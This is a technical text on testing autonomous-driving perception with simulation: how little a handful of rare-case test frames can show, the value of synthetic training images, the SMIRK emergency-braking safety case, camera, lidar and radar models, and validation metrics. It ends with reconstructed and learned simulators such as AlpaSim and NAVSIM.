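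### What twenty test frames can show

Suppose a team has 100,000 labelled frames, and 100 of them (0.1%) show a child stepping out between parked cars at dusk. If the team holds back a fifth of all frames for testing, about 20 of the 20,000 test frames show this case. A detector that misses the child in all 20 loses only 0.1 percentage points of its overall score, so the team has to evaluate this case separately.

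Assume that the detector finds the child in all 20 frames and that the frames are independent. The formula for failure-free miles then gives the highest miss rate q that the test cannot exclude at 95% confidence:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

The detector could still miss one child in seven. The table shows how the bound falls as the test set grows, and how many frames the team must collect in total if the case remains at 0.1%:

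| Independent test frames, no misses | Miss rate not excluded | Frames to collect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5,000 |
| 4 | 53% | 20,000 |
| 20 | 14% | 100,000 |
| 59 | 5% | 295,000 |
| 299 | 1% | 1.5 million |

The 14% bound assumes that the frames are independent, which is doubtful. If the 100 frames come from five crossings of 20 frames each, a random split puts about four frames of each crossing into the test set and leaves 16 very similar ones in the training set. If the team keeps whole crossings together, the test set contains a single crossing. Its 20 frames provide little more information than one independent observation, so the bound is closer to 95% than to 14%.

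Collecting more real data is possible up to a point. For *Object Detection for Autonomous Driving in Chinese Rural Scenes*, Zhu, Lin and Wu (2026) took 4,720 images from 145 minutes of driving. One person labelled each image and another checked it. At that rate, collecting 1.5 million frames to test one case would take about 770 hours of driving. A large carmaker could manage that, but every frame would also need labelling and checking. A case ten times rarer would need ten times as many frames. Some cases are too dangerous to record deliberately, such as a young child running in front of a fast car.

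A simulator can produce 300 such crossings, each with a different child, coat and lighting, and can label them automatically because the position of every object is already in the simulation. *Improving Synthetic Data Quality for Safe AI Engineering Applying GenAI* (Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2024) describes a trade-off between real data, which have the highest quality but are hardest to obtain, and synthetic data, which have the lowest quality but are easiest to obtain. It suggests setting a minimum data quality for each scenario but does not measure what that minimum would have to be.

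In *Synthetic Datasets as a Key to Automated Driving Functions* (2026), IPG Automotive, which makes the simulator CarMaker, claims that synthetic data sets shorten training cycles, reduce costs and "guarantee accurate annotations", but gives no measurements to support this. For its claim that synthetic images improve accuracy, it cites a 2016 study that added scenes from the video game GTA V to real training images.

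If the detector finds the child in all 299 simulated test crossings, its miss rate for simulated children is below 1% at 95% confidence. But the upper bound on its miss rate for real children stays at 14% unless the team can show that the detector misses real and simulated children about equally often.

### Training on synthetic images and testing on real ones

Experiments on training data usually report mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 that is averaged over all object types and falls with both missed objects and false detections. *RealDriveSim* (2025) compares detectors trained only on synthetic images and tested on Cityscapes, a set of real street scenes. The scores range from 9.9 for the synthetic data set VIPER to 48.6 for RealDriveSim, the paper's own data set. For pedestrians alone, an older set, Synscapes, scored higher than RealDriveSim, with 61.6 against 56.4.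 Synthetic data sets therefore differ greatly in value, and the average score does not show which one is best for a pedestrian detector.

*Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) examines whether synthetic images can stand in for real ones from the region where a car will drive. It uses a digital replica of that region and two detectors that locate objects in three dimensions, DETR3D and PETR:

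| Training images | DETR3D (mAP) | PETR (mAP) |
|---|---|---|
| Real, from the target region | 48.8 | 55.2 |
| Real, from other regions | 40.0 | 50.6 |
| Synthetic, without the replica | 29.4 | 34.4 |
| Synthetic, including the replica | 45.5 | 49.1 |
| Real from other regions, plus all synthetic | 51.0 | 55.8 |

Synthetic images that included the replica scored higher than real images from elsewhere with DETR3D, but slightly lower with PETR. The mixture scored highest with both detectors. At distances below 15 metres, where a missed object leaves the least time to react, synthetic images alone scored lower than real images from elsewhere with both detectors, so the replica's benefit with DETR3D came from objects further away.

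Synthetic images can improve a detector, but adding too many can cancel the benefit. Zhu and colleagues trained 13 detectors on 4,200 real images of Chinese rural roads and then added 2,100 or 4,200 synthetic ones. On 517 real test images, adding 2,100 improved detection, and the best detector reached an mAP of 75.8. Adding 4,200 cancelled the improvement, which they attribute to differences between synthetic and real images. Their ratio is not a general rule, since they also cite a study in which accuracy peaked at four synthetic images for every real one. Their test images come from the same recording campaign in one county as the real training images, which favours real training data. A test in another province might have shown a larger benefit from synthetic variety.

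*The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance* (2025) found a similar result outside driving, in pallet detection. A widely used detector did far worse when trained on up to 500 synthetic images than when trained on 160 real ones, but adding synthetic images to a tenth of the real images clearly improved the result.

The choice of test data can change which training mixture appears best. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) trained detectors for an event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of full images, on mixtures of real and simulated data. On a validation set that was 47% synthetic, balanced mixtures did best, and the mostly real training set did much worse. On purely real test data, scores rose more or less steadily with the share of real training data. Choosing a mixture based on the partly synthetic set would therefore have led to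 worse detection on real data.

*Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) attributes the drop in performance on real images to differences between synthetic and real data in object appearance, environment, sensor, background and scene composition. Better rendering addresses only some of these differences, so a realistically rendered street is still a poor training example if it is emptier than real streets.

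### SMIRK, a safety case built on simulated pedestrians

SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that exists only in simulation, is the most complete public example of data requirements for a driving function. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) followed AMLAS from the first requirement to the last test and published the software, the data and the safety case. They chose a very narrow ODD: a rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

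When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car will hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. Before the car brakes, a "safety cage" checks whether the image resembles the training data, using an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. Because the autoencoder was trained only on that data, it reconstructs unfamiliar images badly, and the safety cage rejects an image when the reconstruction error is too large. This should prevent the car from braking for an unfamiliar object such as a traffic cone.

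Borg and colleagues derived 20 data requirements and linked them to the safety requirements in a table. For example, the network must recognise pedestrians whatever they look like, so the data must include every type of pedestrian in the ODD. They generated all images with the commercial simulator ESI Pro-SiVIC. Eight human figures each walked or ran through 616 combinations of speed, direction and distance. To prevent leakage, the team divided the data by figure. The training data contained three adults, and the verification data contained three other figures, a woman in business clothes, a child and a construction worker. Engineers who had not developed the network verified it.

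On the verification data, the detector alone missed pedestrians within 50 metres in 0.18% of the images, against a limit of 7%. But it made 0.21 false detections per 100 images within 80 metres, about twice the permitted 0.1. The safety cage reduced this to 0.015, which met the requirement, but it raised the share of missed pedestrians to 3.2% because it also rejected some correct detections.

In the published results by group, the construction worker accounts for more than nine tenths of the additional misses caused by the autoencoder. He was the only man in the verification data, and the number of missed images of men rose from 54 to 2,600. None of the training figures wore work clothes, and this gap in the training data probably led the autoencoder, which was meant to make the system safer, to reject images of him. The rates still met the requirements, and the car stopped in time in all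 four system tests with the construction worker.

In all 25 system tests with pedestrians, SMIRK began to brake at the first possible moment. It avoided a collision in 23 of them. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 20 metres ahead of the car in one and 15 metres in the other. SMIRK never braked for the simple shapes, such as cubes and cones, that represented non-pedestrian objects.

The 208,884 verification images are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they show only three people. Even if these three were a random sample of pedestrians and the detector had made no errors on them, it could still fail on up to 63% of other people at 95% confidence, by the same formula as for the child at dusk. The examples without pedestrians are even less varied. Borg and colleagues note that a simulated scene contains only what a script puts there, and that hardly anything changed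 in theirs apart from moving clouds. A real road has bushes, shadows and plastic bags. Borg and colleagues leave open how to specify requirements for such negative examples when all data come from a simulator.

They also warn that nobody should use SMIRK in a real car. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021) describes plans for later versions with a wider ODD and a mix of real and synthetic training data.

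### When one simulator supplies both training and test data

Training and testing in one simulator was consistent with SMIRK's purpose, but it is circular for a detector that will go into a real car. Suppose the simulator draws pedestrians with slightly sharper outlines than the background. The network can learn to rely on this difference, and it will do well in testing because the test images contain the same outlines. A real camera does not produce them, so the detector may fail on the road.

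DENSO's parking system had this weakness because its detector was both trained and tested on images from Prescan. For a detector that mistakes shadows for obstacles, Abbaspour and colleagues similarly recommend generating difficult shadows in a simulator, adding them to the test set and treating the results as objective evidence of safety. The results are such evidence only if simulated shadows confuse the detector in the same way as real ones.

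The circularity can begin before any image is generated. To decide which kinds of pedestrian belong in SMIRK's ODD, Borg and colleagues used the simulator's catalogue of figures instead of observing traffic. All the children in it are boys and all the road workers are men. The requirement to include every type of pedestrian was easy to meet because the types came from that catalogue.

Using different pedestrian figures for training and testing, along with an independent test team, as in SMIRK, prevents the detector from passing by memorising individual pedestrians, but it does not remove peculiarities that all the simulated images share. A second simulator can expose these peculiarities only if its own images do not have them. Testing on real images is the most direct remedy. A team can record enough real images of common situations, but for rare ones it still has only the 20 frames.

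Under AMLAS, developers therefore also have to examine the simulator, identify how it differs from reality and demonstrate that the differences do not matter for safety. They should record the simulator's settings so that others can repeat the data collection. The simulator may need separate approval, as some software tools do in aviation.

The German research project KI Data Tooling (2020–2023) recorded traffic at two junctions, in Aschaffenburg and Braunschweig, as a basis for digital twins. Hemion, Hengsbach and colleagues (2024), in *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, the final report of the simulation company dSPACE, first compared real and synthetic images directly with several similarity measures. One measure gave its highest ratings to image pairs with large areas in shadow and poor ratings to well-lit pairs that looked alike to people. They concluded that similarity between images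 is not enough, and that a detector should perform equally well on real and synthetic images.

Hemion and colleagues compared a detector's scores on KITTI, a public set of real drives, and its synthetic copy VKITTI. At first, the detector scored higher on the synthetic images in four of six scenes, but the two sets were labelled differently. The simulator had labelled many distant cars that were no longer recognisable in the image, while the human annotators had left them out. When the researchers kept only the boxes present in both sets, the scores in these scenes moved closer together, which shows that even exact labels from a simulator can distort a comparison.

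A detector may also make different errors on real and synthetic images even when its average scores are equal. In one recording from the Aschaffenburg junction, with glare and reflections on the road, a detector mistook a cyclist for a motorcycle in some images and missed him in others. A useful twin would have to cause the same errors. Engineers could then change the lighting in the twin and see when the errors disappear. Hemion and colleagues suspect that synthetic night images are often too clear, so that a detector finds more in them than in real ones. They would consider this a flaw in the synthetic images, even though it raises the score.

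Their own twin of the junction took five days to build and used default settings for sun, weather and camera, so its shadows and brightness did not match the recordings. These settings are easy to correct, but a team can check a twin only against a scene it has recorded, and this limitation is harder to overcome. There is no recording of the child in front of the fast car, so the team has to assume that a simulator which reproduces the detector's errors with ordinary pedestrians will also reproduce them with her.

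## Models of sensors, vehicles and traffic

Sensor models turn a simulated scene into pixels, laser echoes or radar signals. They determine whether a simulated child at dusk causes the same detection errors as a real one. Vehicle and traffic models simulate how the car and the traffic around it move. Each model covers only part of the real physics or behaviour, and an omission that is harmless in one test can change the result of another.

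### From object lists to sensor signals

The simplest sensor model takes the exact positions of all objects from the simulator and passes on those within the sensor's field of view, without computing a sensor signal. *A Multi-Layered Approach for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap of Radar Perception* (Ngo, Bauer and Resch, 2021) describes such idealised models as suitable for early tests because they are simple and run fast. They are enough for trying out a braking rule, but such a test leaves out the trained detector.

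A statistical error model introduces errors into the object list by dropping some objects, shifting others and adding a few that do not exist, at rates estimated from recordings of a real sensor and its software. *PEM* (2023) proposes a perception error model for virtual testing. Such models suit developing a planner that must cope with imperfect perception. Ngo and colleagues also cite their use in choosing a car's sensors early in development, since engineers can easily change the models' settings.

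A statistical model has to reproduce how long errors last as well as how often they occur. In the braking example, the car hits the pedestrian if the detector misses her in all of the first seven images. If the model drops her from each image independently with a probability of 10%, this happens once in ten million approaches (0.1⁷). But a real detector that misses her in one image because of her dark coat will probably miss her in the next one too. In the extreme case, it misses one pedestrian in ten in every image and always detects the others. The average miss rate is still 10%, but one approach in ten ends in a collision.

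A physics-based model computes the signal itself, such as a camera image, a laser point cloud or a radar spectrum. Engineers need such a model to run the trained detector in the loop, first as software and later on the control unit. Physics-based models take much more computing time and require a detailed description of the surfaces in the scene. *Enhancing Radar Model Validation Methodology for Virtual Validation of Automated Driving Functions* (Elster, 2025) also describes phenomenological models, which approximate selected sensor effects mathematically instead of simulating the physics in full.

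### Cameras

A camera model starts from the shapes and materials in the scene, the light sources and the position of the camera. A renderer computes how much light reaches each pixel. The model then has to imitate the lens, which distorts and blurs the image, and the electronics, which set the exposure, add noise and convert the measurements into an image. Some simulators, including CARLA, use game engines. Game developers want images that look convincing to people and render quickly, so they have little reason to imitate the faults of a particular car camera.

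A learned detector may well respond to those faults. At dusk, a real camera exposes for longer and amplifies the signal, so a walking pedestrian's edges are slightly smeared and the image is noisier. A model that leaves this out shows the pedestrian with clean outlines, and Hemion and colleagues suspected a similar fault in synthetic night images. People easily overlook such differences, yet *Data-driven Camera and Lidar Simulation Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024) found that visual inspection is the most common way to validate perception sensor models. Some newer simulators replace the hand-built chain with a network trained on recordings, which changes the kind of errors to look for.

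### Lidar and radar

A lidar sensor emits laser pulses and measures the time τ until each echo returns. The light travels to the object and back, so the distance is R = c·τ/2, where c is the speed of light. A basic lidar model traces one ray per pulse through the scene and returns the exact point where it hits a surface. A real sensor, by contrast, returns no point from a dark coat if the echo is too weak, and it can report false points where the beam hits raindrops.

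Haider, Pigniczki and colleagues (2023), in *A Methodology to Model the Rain and Fog Effect on the Performance*, of automotive lidar, included these effects in a model of a commercial sensor, the Blickfeld Cube 1. The simulator CarMaker supplies the delay and strength of each echo from the scene. A rain module generates individual drops of random size and checks which of them each beam hits. The model then calculates how much light the drops scatter back and how much they remove from the beam. For a surface of reflectivity ρ at distance R, the received power is proportional to

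(ρ / R²) · exp(−2σR),

where σ, the extinction coefficient, describes the loss per metre and the factor 2 accounts for the return trip. The last steps imitate the light detector, the amplifier and the software that picks out echoes from the noise.

For fog, the model sets σ to 3 divided by the visibility. If the visibility is 50 metres, a pedestrian 15 metres away returns only about 17% of the light she would return in clear air. Light scattered back from the droplets also raises the noise in the sensor, which can hide a dark object nearby. Haider and colleagues therefore consider adding random false points to a dry-weather recording inadequate for accurate tests. Such a recording would still give a detector too many true points from a dark coat.

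A radar sensor emits radio waves and measures the distance, relative speed and direction of whatever reflects them. If one ignores losses in the air and detours via the road surface, the received power is proportional to

S / r⁴,

where r is the distance and S, the radar cross section, describes how strongly an object reflects towards the sensor. To measure how S varies, Elster had 14 vehicles drive a slalom in front of a car that carried six identical radars, one above the other. The vehicles differed by up to 7 decibels, a factor of five in power. Because power falls with the fourth power of distance, the weakest reflector at 100 metres gives about the same echo as the strongest at 150 metres. A model that assigns every car the same cross section will therefore detect some of them too early.

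*Measurements revealing Challenges in Radar Sensor Modeling for Virtual Validation* describes three effects that are hard to model. An object's radar cross section changes with the viewing angle. Waves that bounce off the road can strengthen or weaken the direct echo. In Elster's slalom tests, the values from the lowest radar scattered most, which he attributes to these reflections. A radar also cannot always separate neighbouring objects. With a typical angular resolution of 3°, two objects 50 metres away must be about 2.6 metres apart sideways for the radar to separate them, unless they differ in distance or speed. A pedestrian beside a parked car can disappear in the car's echo, while an idealised model still outputs the pedestrian as a separate object, which makes the detector's task too easy.

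### The car and the traffic around it

A vehicle dynamics model computes how the car moves from the steering, braking and acceleration commands. The simplest versions treat the car as a point or as a bicycle with one wheel per axle. More detailed ones also model the tyres, suspension and brakes.

The earlier stopping-distance calculation assumed that the brakes reach full force at once. If the force builds up evenly over 0.2 seconds, a car at 50 km/h needs another 1.4 metres to stop, which is its speed multiplied by half the build-up time. With detection at 25 metres the car still stops in time, but with detection at 17 metres the extra distance causes a collision.

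Suspension affects a pedestrian detector because it moves the camera. Suppose a network has learned to judge distance from how far below the horizon a pedestrian's feet appear. For a camera 1.4 metres above the road and a pedestrian 25 metres away, this angle is 3.2°. If the car's nose dips by 1° under braking, the feet appear 1° higher in the image, and the network estimates the distance as about 36 metres. The planner might then release the brakes. A vehicle model without suspension keeps the camera level, so the simulation does not reproduce this error.

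Schütt and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail in traffic models. Macroscopic models treat traffic as a fluid, and mesoscopic models treat it as particles without individual properties. In microscopic models, each road user has its own state and behaviour, and nanoscopic models also divide each vehicle into coupled parts. Tests of driving functions mostly use the two most detailed levels, because the tested car has to react to individual road users.

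A microscopic driver model typically uses a few rules to compute an acceleration from the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead. Wiedemann99, a model in the traffic simulator PTV Vissim, has ten parameters, including the time gap a driver likes to keep. Such rules usually leave out distraction, misjudgement and eye contact. A simulated pedestrian may follow a script and walk on at a constant speed, although a real one might stop or jump back. A learned planner can adapt to these regularities. If every simulated driver brakes for a car that cuts in, a planner trained in that traffic may learn to cut in too closely.

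### How engineers check a single model

Engineers first verify that the code solves its equations correctly. They can test it on cases with known answers. In a lidar model, for example, the echo from a plate 30 metres away must arrive after 200 nanoseconds. Passing such a test does not show whether the equations describe a real sensor.

The next step is to calibrate the model, which means adjusting its parameters until its output fits a set of measurements. A model with enough adjustable parameters will fit even if its equations are wrong, so validation requires a comparison with other measurements. For example, a lidar model calibrated with measurements of a plate at 20 metres could be validated with measurements of one at 40 metres. Schütt and colleagues mention a statistical method for vehicle dynamics that validates the model separately from its parameters. This helps to find the source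 of an error, because a tyre model may have the right equations but use the friction value of a different tyre.

The measurements have errors of their own. To compare a radar model with a test drive, engineers record the positions of all vehicles with reference instruments, recreate the drive in the simulator and compare the radar signals. Elster asks for reference instruments about ten times as accurate as the sensor under test. To find out how well real measurements agree with each other, he recorded an empty scene eight times on each of two days and dismantled the set-up in between. The received power differed by a median of 0.3 decibels between the days. In another experiment, rain changed it by about 1 decibel. Requiring a model to match reality to within 0.1 decibels would therefore make no sense, because measurements with the same radar differ by more than that after reassembly. A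 perfect model of dry conditions would also appear to be wrong by 1 decibel if engineers compared it with measurements taken in rain.

A model's validated range is the set of conditions in which engineers have compared it with measurements and found it adequate. They cannot measure every combination of distance, weather and object, so they choose the conditions in which the model is most likely to fail. The model also produces results outside the validated range, and these look just as precise.

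### The area validation metric

To state how well simulated values agree with measured ones, many engineers compare their cumulative distributions. F(x) is the share of values that are no greater than x, so it rises from 0 to 1 as x increases. The area validation metric is the area between the simulated and the measured curve:

d = ∫ |F_sim(x) − F_meas(x)| dx.

*Uncertainty Quantification in Case of Imperfect Models* (2020) traces the method to Roy and Oberkampf (2011), who wanted to detect errors in a model's basic assumptions.

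Suppose a lidar repeatedly measures the distance to a plate, and the model returns the same values plus a constant 0.2 metres. The cumulative distribution of the simulated values is then F_sim(x) = F_meas(x − 0.2), the measured curve shifted 0.2 metres to the right. The horizontal gap between the curves is 0.2 metres at every height from 0 to 1, so the area between them is 0.2 m × 1 = 0.2 m. The metric has the same unit as the measured quantity, so engineers can compare it directly with a safety margin. If the braking test leaves a margin of 0.8 metres, an offset of 0.2 metres will not change whether the test is passed.

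Other measures do not always increase as simulated values move further from real ones. *Automated Quality Assessment of Space-Continuous Models for Pedestrian Dynamics* (2018) compares the speeds of simulated and real pedestrians by the largest vertical gap between their cumulative distribution curves. For lidar readings that vary by only a few centimetres, this gap is 1 whether the simulated readings are offset from the real ones by 0.2 metres or by 20 metres.

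Different kinds of error can give the same area. If the real lidar returns 29.8 metres half the time and 30.2 metres the other half, while the model always returns 30 metres, the area is again 0.2 metres. Here the model's average is correct, but the scatter is missing. Elster therefore uses two numbers, the bias, which is the constant part of the difference, and the area that remains after shifting the simulated curve by the bias. The constant offset gives 0.2 and 0 metres, and the missing scatter gives 0 and 0.2 metres.

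Both versions ignore the order of the values, so a model can get a perfect score of zero even if it produces the right errors in the wrong images. This matters because the order can determine whether the car stops.

### A lidar model in artificial rain

Haider and colleagues compared their lidar model with a real sensor in a Japanese rain facility and a German fog chamber. The targets were flat plates that reflect 3% or 10% of the light, at distances of up to 20 metres. The rain ranged from 16 to 98 millimetres per hour. The table gives the average deviation of the model from the measurement, as a percentage of the measured value:

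| Quantity | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of signal | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 4.3% | 15.7% |
| Share of points on the target still detected | 2.1% | 7.5% |
| False points from drops | 14.7% | 48.2% |

The 2.1% is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because the real sensor still detected the dark plate reliably at 20 metres in the heaviest rain. A model that ignored rain might also have come close. False points are a harder test, and in fog the model was wrong by almost half. Haider and colleagues had not measured the sizes of the fog droplets, which may explain part of the error.

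The accuracy of the rain simulations depended on drop sizes. The figures in the table come from simulations with the drop sizes recorded in the facility. With a standard textbook distribution of raindrop sizes, the error in signal loss rose from 16.2% to 31.6%, and the error in the signal-to-noise ratio from 4.3% to 9.1%. The better results with the recorded sizes support the model's optics. But the facility's rain was artificial, and the model has been validated only for flat plates in sprayed water. Extending it to a pedestrian in natural rain requires evidence that the two kinds of rain affect a sensor alike.

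*From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines this question at another facility. Its "simulated rainfall" is water sprayed over a test lane, not computed rain. The team measured the size and speed of the drops at 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres, always at the drizzle setting. They compared these measurements with more than 10,000 one-minute samples of natural rain, collected over a year in Zhengzhou, China.

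The nozzles produced too many small, slow drops. The amount of rain also varied greatly within the area, with averages between 6.4 and 15.8 millimetres per hour along six parallel paths. For each path, Xia and colleagues calculated which natural rain intensity it best represents, how uncertain this value is, and how realistic the drops are on a scale that ends at 1. They then placed a dummy in the spray and compared its lidar echoes with recordings of the same kind of dummy in natural rain. Four of the paths illustrate the result:

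| Path | Equivalent natural rain (mm/h) | Realism of the drops | Lidar points on the dummy |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | 13.19 ± 1.75 | 0.23 | Near or below the lower limit for natural rain |
| IV | 11.54 ± 0.31 | 0.43 | Close to natural rain |
| V | 5.48 ± 0.87 | 0.69 | Far too many |
| VI | 8.28 ± 0.34 | 0.46 | Close to natural rain |

Path V had the most realistic drops but an unrealistic effect on the lidar. Xia and colleagues recommend paths IV and VI, where the rain was steady and the lidar responded much as in natural rain, although the drops scored below 0.5. The scores depend on weights they chose, and the test covered only one facility, one setting, one type of lidar and one dummy. It did not include a detector, so it does not show whether a network would find the dummy equally often in the facility's rain and in natural rain.

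Xia and colleagues cite measurements from two European facilities that also show the nominal setting to be a poor description of the rain. At one facility, a setting of 50 millimetres per hour produced 31.2 on average, and at the other, a setting of 175 produced about 139. An engineer who relied on the first setting would consider a lidar model validated for rain about 60% heavier than the rain in the test.

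### Small signal errors and large output errors

A sensor model with a small average pixel error can still distort a network's output. Consider a much simplified detector whose confidence score is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, half with weight +w and half with weight −w. Suppose every simulated pixel is wrong by the same small amount ε, so that the average absolute error is always ε. The change in the score then depends on the signs of the errors. If the signs are random, the errors largely cancel, and the score typically changes by w·ε·√10,000 = 100·w·ε. If every error has the same sign as its pixel's weight, the score changes by 10,000·w·ε. If every pixel is too bright by ε, the score does not change.

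Outlines that are slightly too sharp everywhere are closer to the second case, because the error follows a pattern that the network uses. A real network is more complex than a simple sum, but it also combines many small differences and then applies a threshold, so a slight change in the image can turn a detection into a miss.

*Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) compared generated street images with matching target images using three standard similarity scores. The scores did not show whether driving networks work the same way on real and synthetic images.

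Ngo and colleagues found something similar for radar. They recorded a car driving a figure of eight in front of a stationary radar on a proving ground. They then recreated the drive in simulation with an idealised model, a statistical model learned from real measurements and a model based on ray tracing, which follows the paths of the radar waves. Tracking software estimated the car's position and outline from the real and the simulated radar points.

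| Comparison with the real radar | Idealised | Statistical | Ray tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between radar points (lower is better) | 0.381 | 0.051 | 0.152 |
| Overlap of the tracked outlines (higher is better) | 0.545 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| Error in tracked position, lengthwise (lower is better) | 0.292 | 0.287 | 0.231 |

The idealised model had by far the least realistic radar points but gave the most realistic outlines. This is because the tracker produces an outline close to the car's true one both from real data and from idealised points, which are spread evenly around the car. Ray tracing put most points on the car's visible edge, which distorted the outline, but it had the smallest position error. Averaged over all measures, it came closest to reality in almost all test scenarios, but not when several cars crossed in front of the radar. The average weights each group of measures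 equally, which Ngo and colleagues think may not suit every purpose.

Engineers therefore need to compare both the signals and the outputs. Agreement between outputs is more direct evidence for a test verdict, but it applies only to the network compared, because a retrained detector may respond to other details of the same images. The signal comparison remains valid after retraining and helps locate faults. Most research provides only part of this evidence. Only 61 of the 235 reality-gap studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues examined report measures from more than one of four groups: sensing and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes.

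### Calibrating traffic from the air

No equation describes human behaviour as one does a laser echo, so traffic models depend even more on recorded data. For *An Approach to Systematic Data Acquisition and Data-Driven Simulation* (2024), Eisemann, Fehling-Kaschek and colleagues filmed a German motorway from an ultralight aircraft. A neural network located the vehicles in the images, and tracking software connected the positions into paths. About two minutes of traffic yielded the paths of 178 cars and 33 trucks.

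They used these paths to calibrate Vissim on a simulated three-lane motorway. The model draws each driver's desired speed from a normal distribution, but slower traffic may prevent the driver from reaching it, and the cameras record only actual speeds. An optimisation program therefore ran the simulation repeatedly with different means and standard deviations for cars and trucks, to find the four values under which the recorded speeds were most probable. The best fit was a mean desired speed of 131 km/h for cars, with a standard deviation of 17.5 km/h, and 89 km/h for trucks, with a standard deviation of 6.2 km/h.

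Eisemann and colleagues repeated the search 100 times to check that the result did not depend on the starting point. Most runs arrived at the same values. Some overestimated the spread of car speeds because a few drivers had travelled at more than 160 km/h, and the team suggests treating these drivers as a separate group. Repeating the search tests the optimisation but does not validate the traffic model. The simulated speeds fit the recorded ones well, but the model was calibrated on the same recordings. These cover only two minutes on one road, so they cannot be used to judge the model for rain, rush hour or another country.

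For safety tests, the choice of parameters to calibrate is a bigger limitation. Eisemann and colleagues varied the ten Wiedemann99 parameters one at a time and measured the time to collision, which is the distance between two cars divided by the difference in their speeds. Only the preferred time gap and the moment at which a driver begins to slow down for a slower vehicle had a significant influence, and the calibration had covered neither. Simulated traffic can therefore reproduce the speeds on a motorway and still contain far too few or too many dangerous situations.

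Eisemann and colleagues planned to add the time to collision to the calibration and to record traffic at places with many accidents. Because accidents are too rare to film in sufficient numbers, they intended to collect near misses, which they defined as situations in which an accident was avoided mainly by chance. If the model is right, random variations of these situations should produce about as many simulated accidents as the accident statistics show. They had not yet made this comparison and called their results a proof of concept.

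## Simulators that are themselves learned from data

Eisemann and colleagues used recordings to set a few parameters in a hand-written traffic model. In a learned simulator, a training algorithm derives the images, the sensor signals or the behaviour of the road users directly from recordings, so nobody has to model a lens or write a rule for keeping distance. The images often look much more like a real street than hand-built graphics do. Lambertenghi and colleagues still class such images as synthetic, even if their appearance comes from real measurements.

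The drawback is that the simulator also has training data. Missing night scenes or wrong labels in a driving function's training data cause faults that a good test can expose, but the same defects in the simulator's training data cause faults in the test itself.

### Scenes reconstructed from recordings

A reconstruction starts from a recorded drive, with the position and direction of the camera for every image. An optimisation program searches for a three-dimensional scene that would produce these images. It renders the scene, compares each pixel with the recording, adjusts the scene to reduce the difference, and repeats this many thousands of times. The program can then render the scene from positions where the camera never was.

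A neural radiance field stores the scene in a neural network, which returns a colour and a density for any point in space. To compute a pixel, the renderer samples points along the line of sight. If the i-th point from the camera has colour cᵢ and opacity αᵢ, the colour of the pixel is

C = Σ cᵢ · αᵢ · (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αᵢ₋₁).

The terms in brackets give the share of light that gets past the nearer points. If the line of sight passes through a dark leaf (brightness 0.2, opacity 0.4) and ends at a bright wall (brightness 0.8, opacity 1), the pixel's brightness is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.56.

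Gaussian splatting uses the same sum but represents the scene as soft-edged ellipsoids, often millions of them, each with its own position, shape, colour and opacity. The renderer projects them onto the image and blends them from front to back. This is much faster than querying a network for every sampled point, which matters because a closed-loop test needs new images several times a second. Both methods also reproduce the bushes, shadows and litter that SMIRK's hand-built scenes lacked.

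AlpaSim, an open-source simulator from the chip maker NVIDIA, uses such reconstructions for closed-loop tests. At each step, it places virtual cameras at the simulated car's current position and renders what they would record (*OpenLongTail*, 2026). The driving policy, renderer, traffic, controller and vehicle physics run as separate programs, so a team can replace one without changing the others. Testers can also add artificial delays. According to NVIDIA, AlpaSim came with roughly 900 scenes of 20 seconds each (about five hours in total). NVIDIA's accompanying data set contains 1,727 hours of driving from 25 countries. For the 2026 AlpaSim challenge, KE:SAI and its partners test policies on thousands of unpublished scenes from ten countries.

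The second version of NAVSIM uses Gaussian splatting with less computation. Its developers render views from other positions, headings and speeds before the test, and the score gives more weight to the views that a planner is likely to reach. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that the scores of 83 planners correlated strongly with their closed-loop results and required a sixth as many interactions with the simulator. Those closed-loop results also came from simulation, so the correlation doesn't show whether the scores predict performance on real roads.

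### When the car leaves the recorded path

Recordings constrain the reconstruction only where the cameras had a view. If the recording car passed a parked van on one side, no image shows the van's other side or what stood behind it. The optimisation may leave a hole there or fill it with stray blobs, and either flaw appears in the images as soon as the simulated car takes a different path.

The reconstruction can also put visible objects in the wrong place. Suppose it places a pedestrian 25 metres away instead of 20 and makes her a quarter taller. The image from the recorded position stays the same. But if a lane change moves the simulated car 3.5 metres to the side, she appears about 2° from her correct direction, an error of 0.7 metres at her true distance. Other images from the same drive usually correct such errors, because the direction of most objects changes as the car moves. The direction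 of objects straight ahead hardly changes, so engineers need other measurements, such as lidar, to determine their distance.

Even on the recorded path, the reconstructed images may contain less noise than the originals. The optimisation fits a single scene to many images, so noise that varies from image to image averages out. Unless the renderer adds noise again, the child at dusk may be easier to detect in the reconstruction than in the recording.

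Test rules can keep the car close to the recording. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system, to follow a route and tested it in 433 AlpaSim scenes. A run scored zero if the car caused a collision, left the road or strayed four metres or more from its route corridor. The four-metre limit reduces the influence of artefacts but also prevents tests of wide evasive manoeuvres.

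Some false results come from the simulator's controller rather than its images. When Gao and colleagues passed their policy's plan directly to AlpaSim's controller, the car spun in 32 of the 433 scenes. The controller steers when a plan requires more deceleration than the brakes can deliver. The spins disappeared when ordinary code adjusted the planned speed before the plan reached the controller.

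### World models that generate the drive

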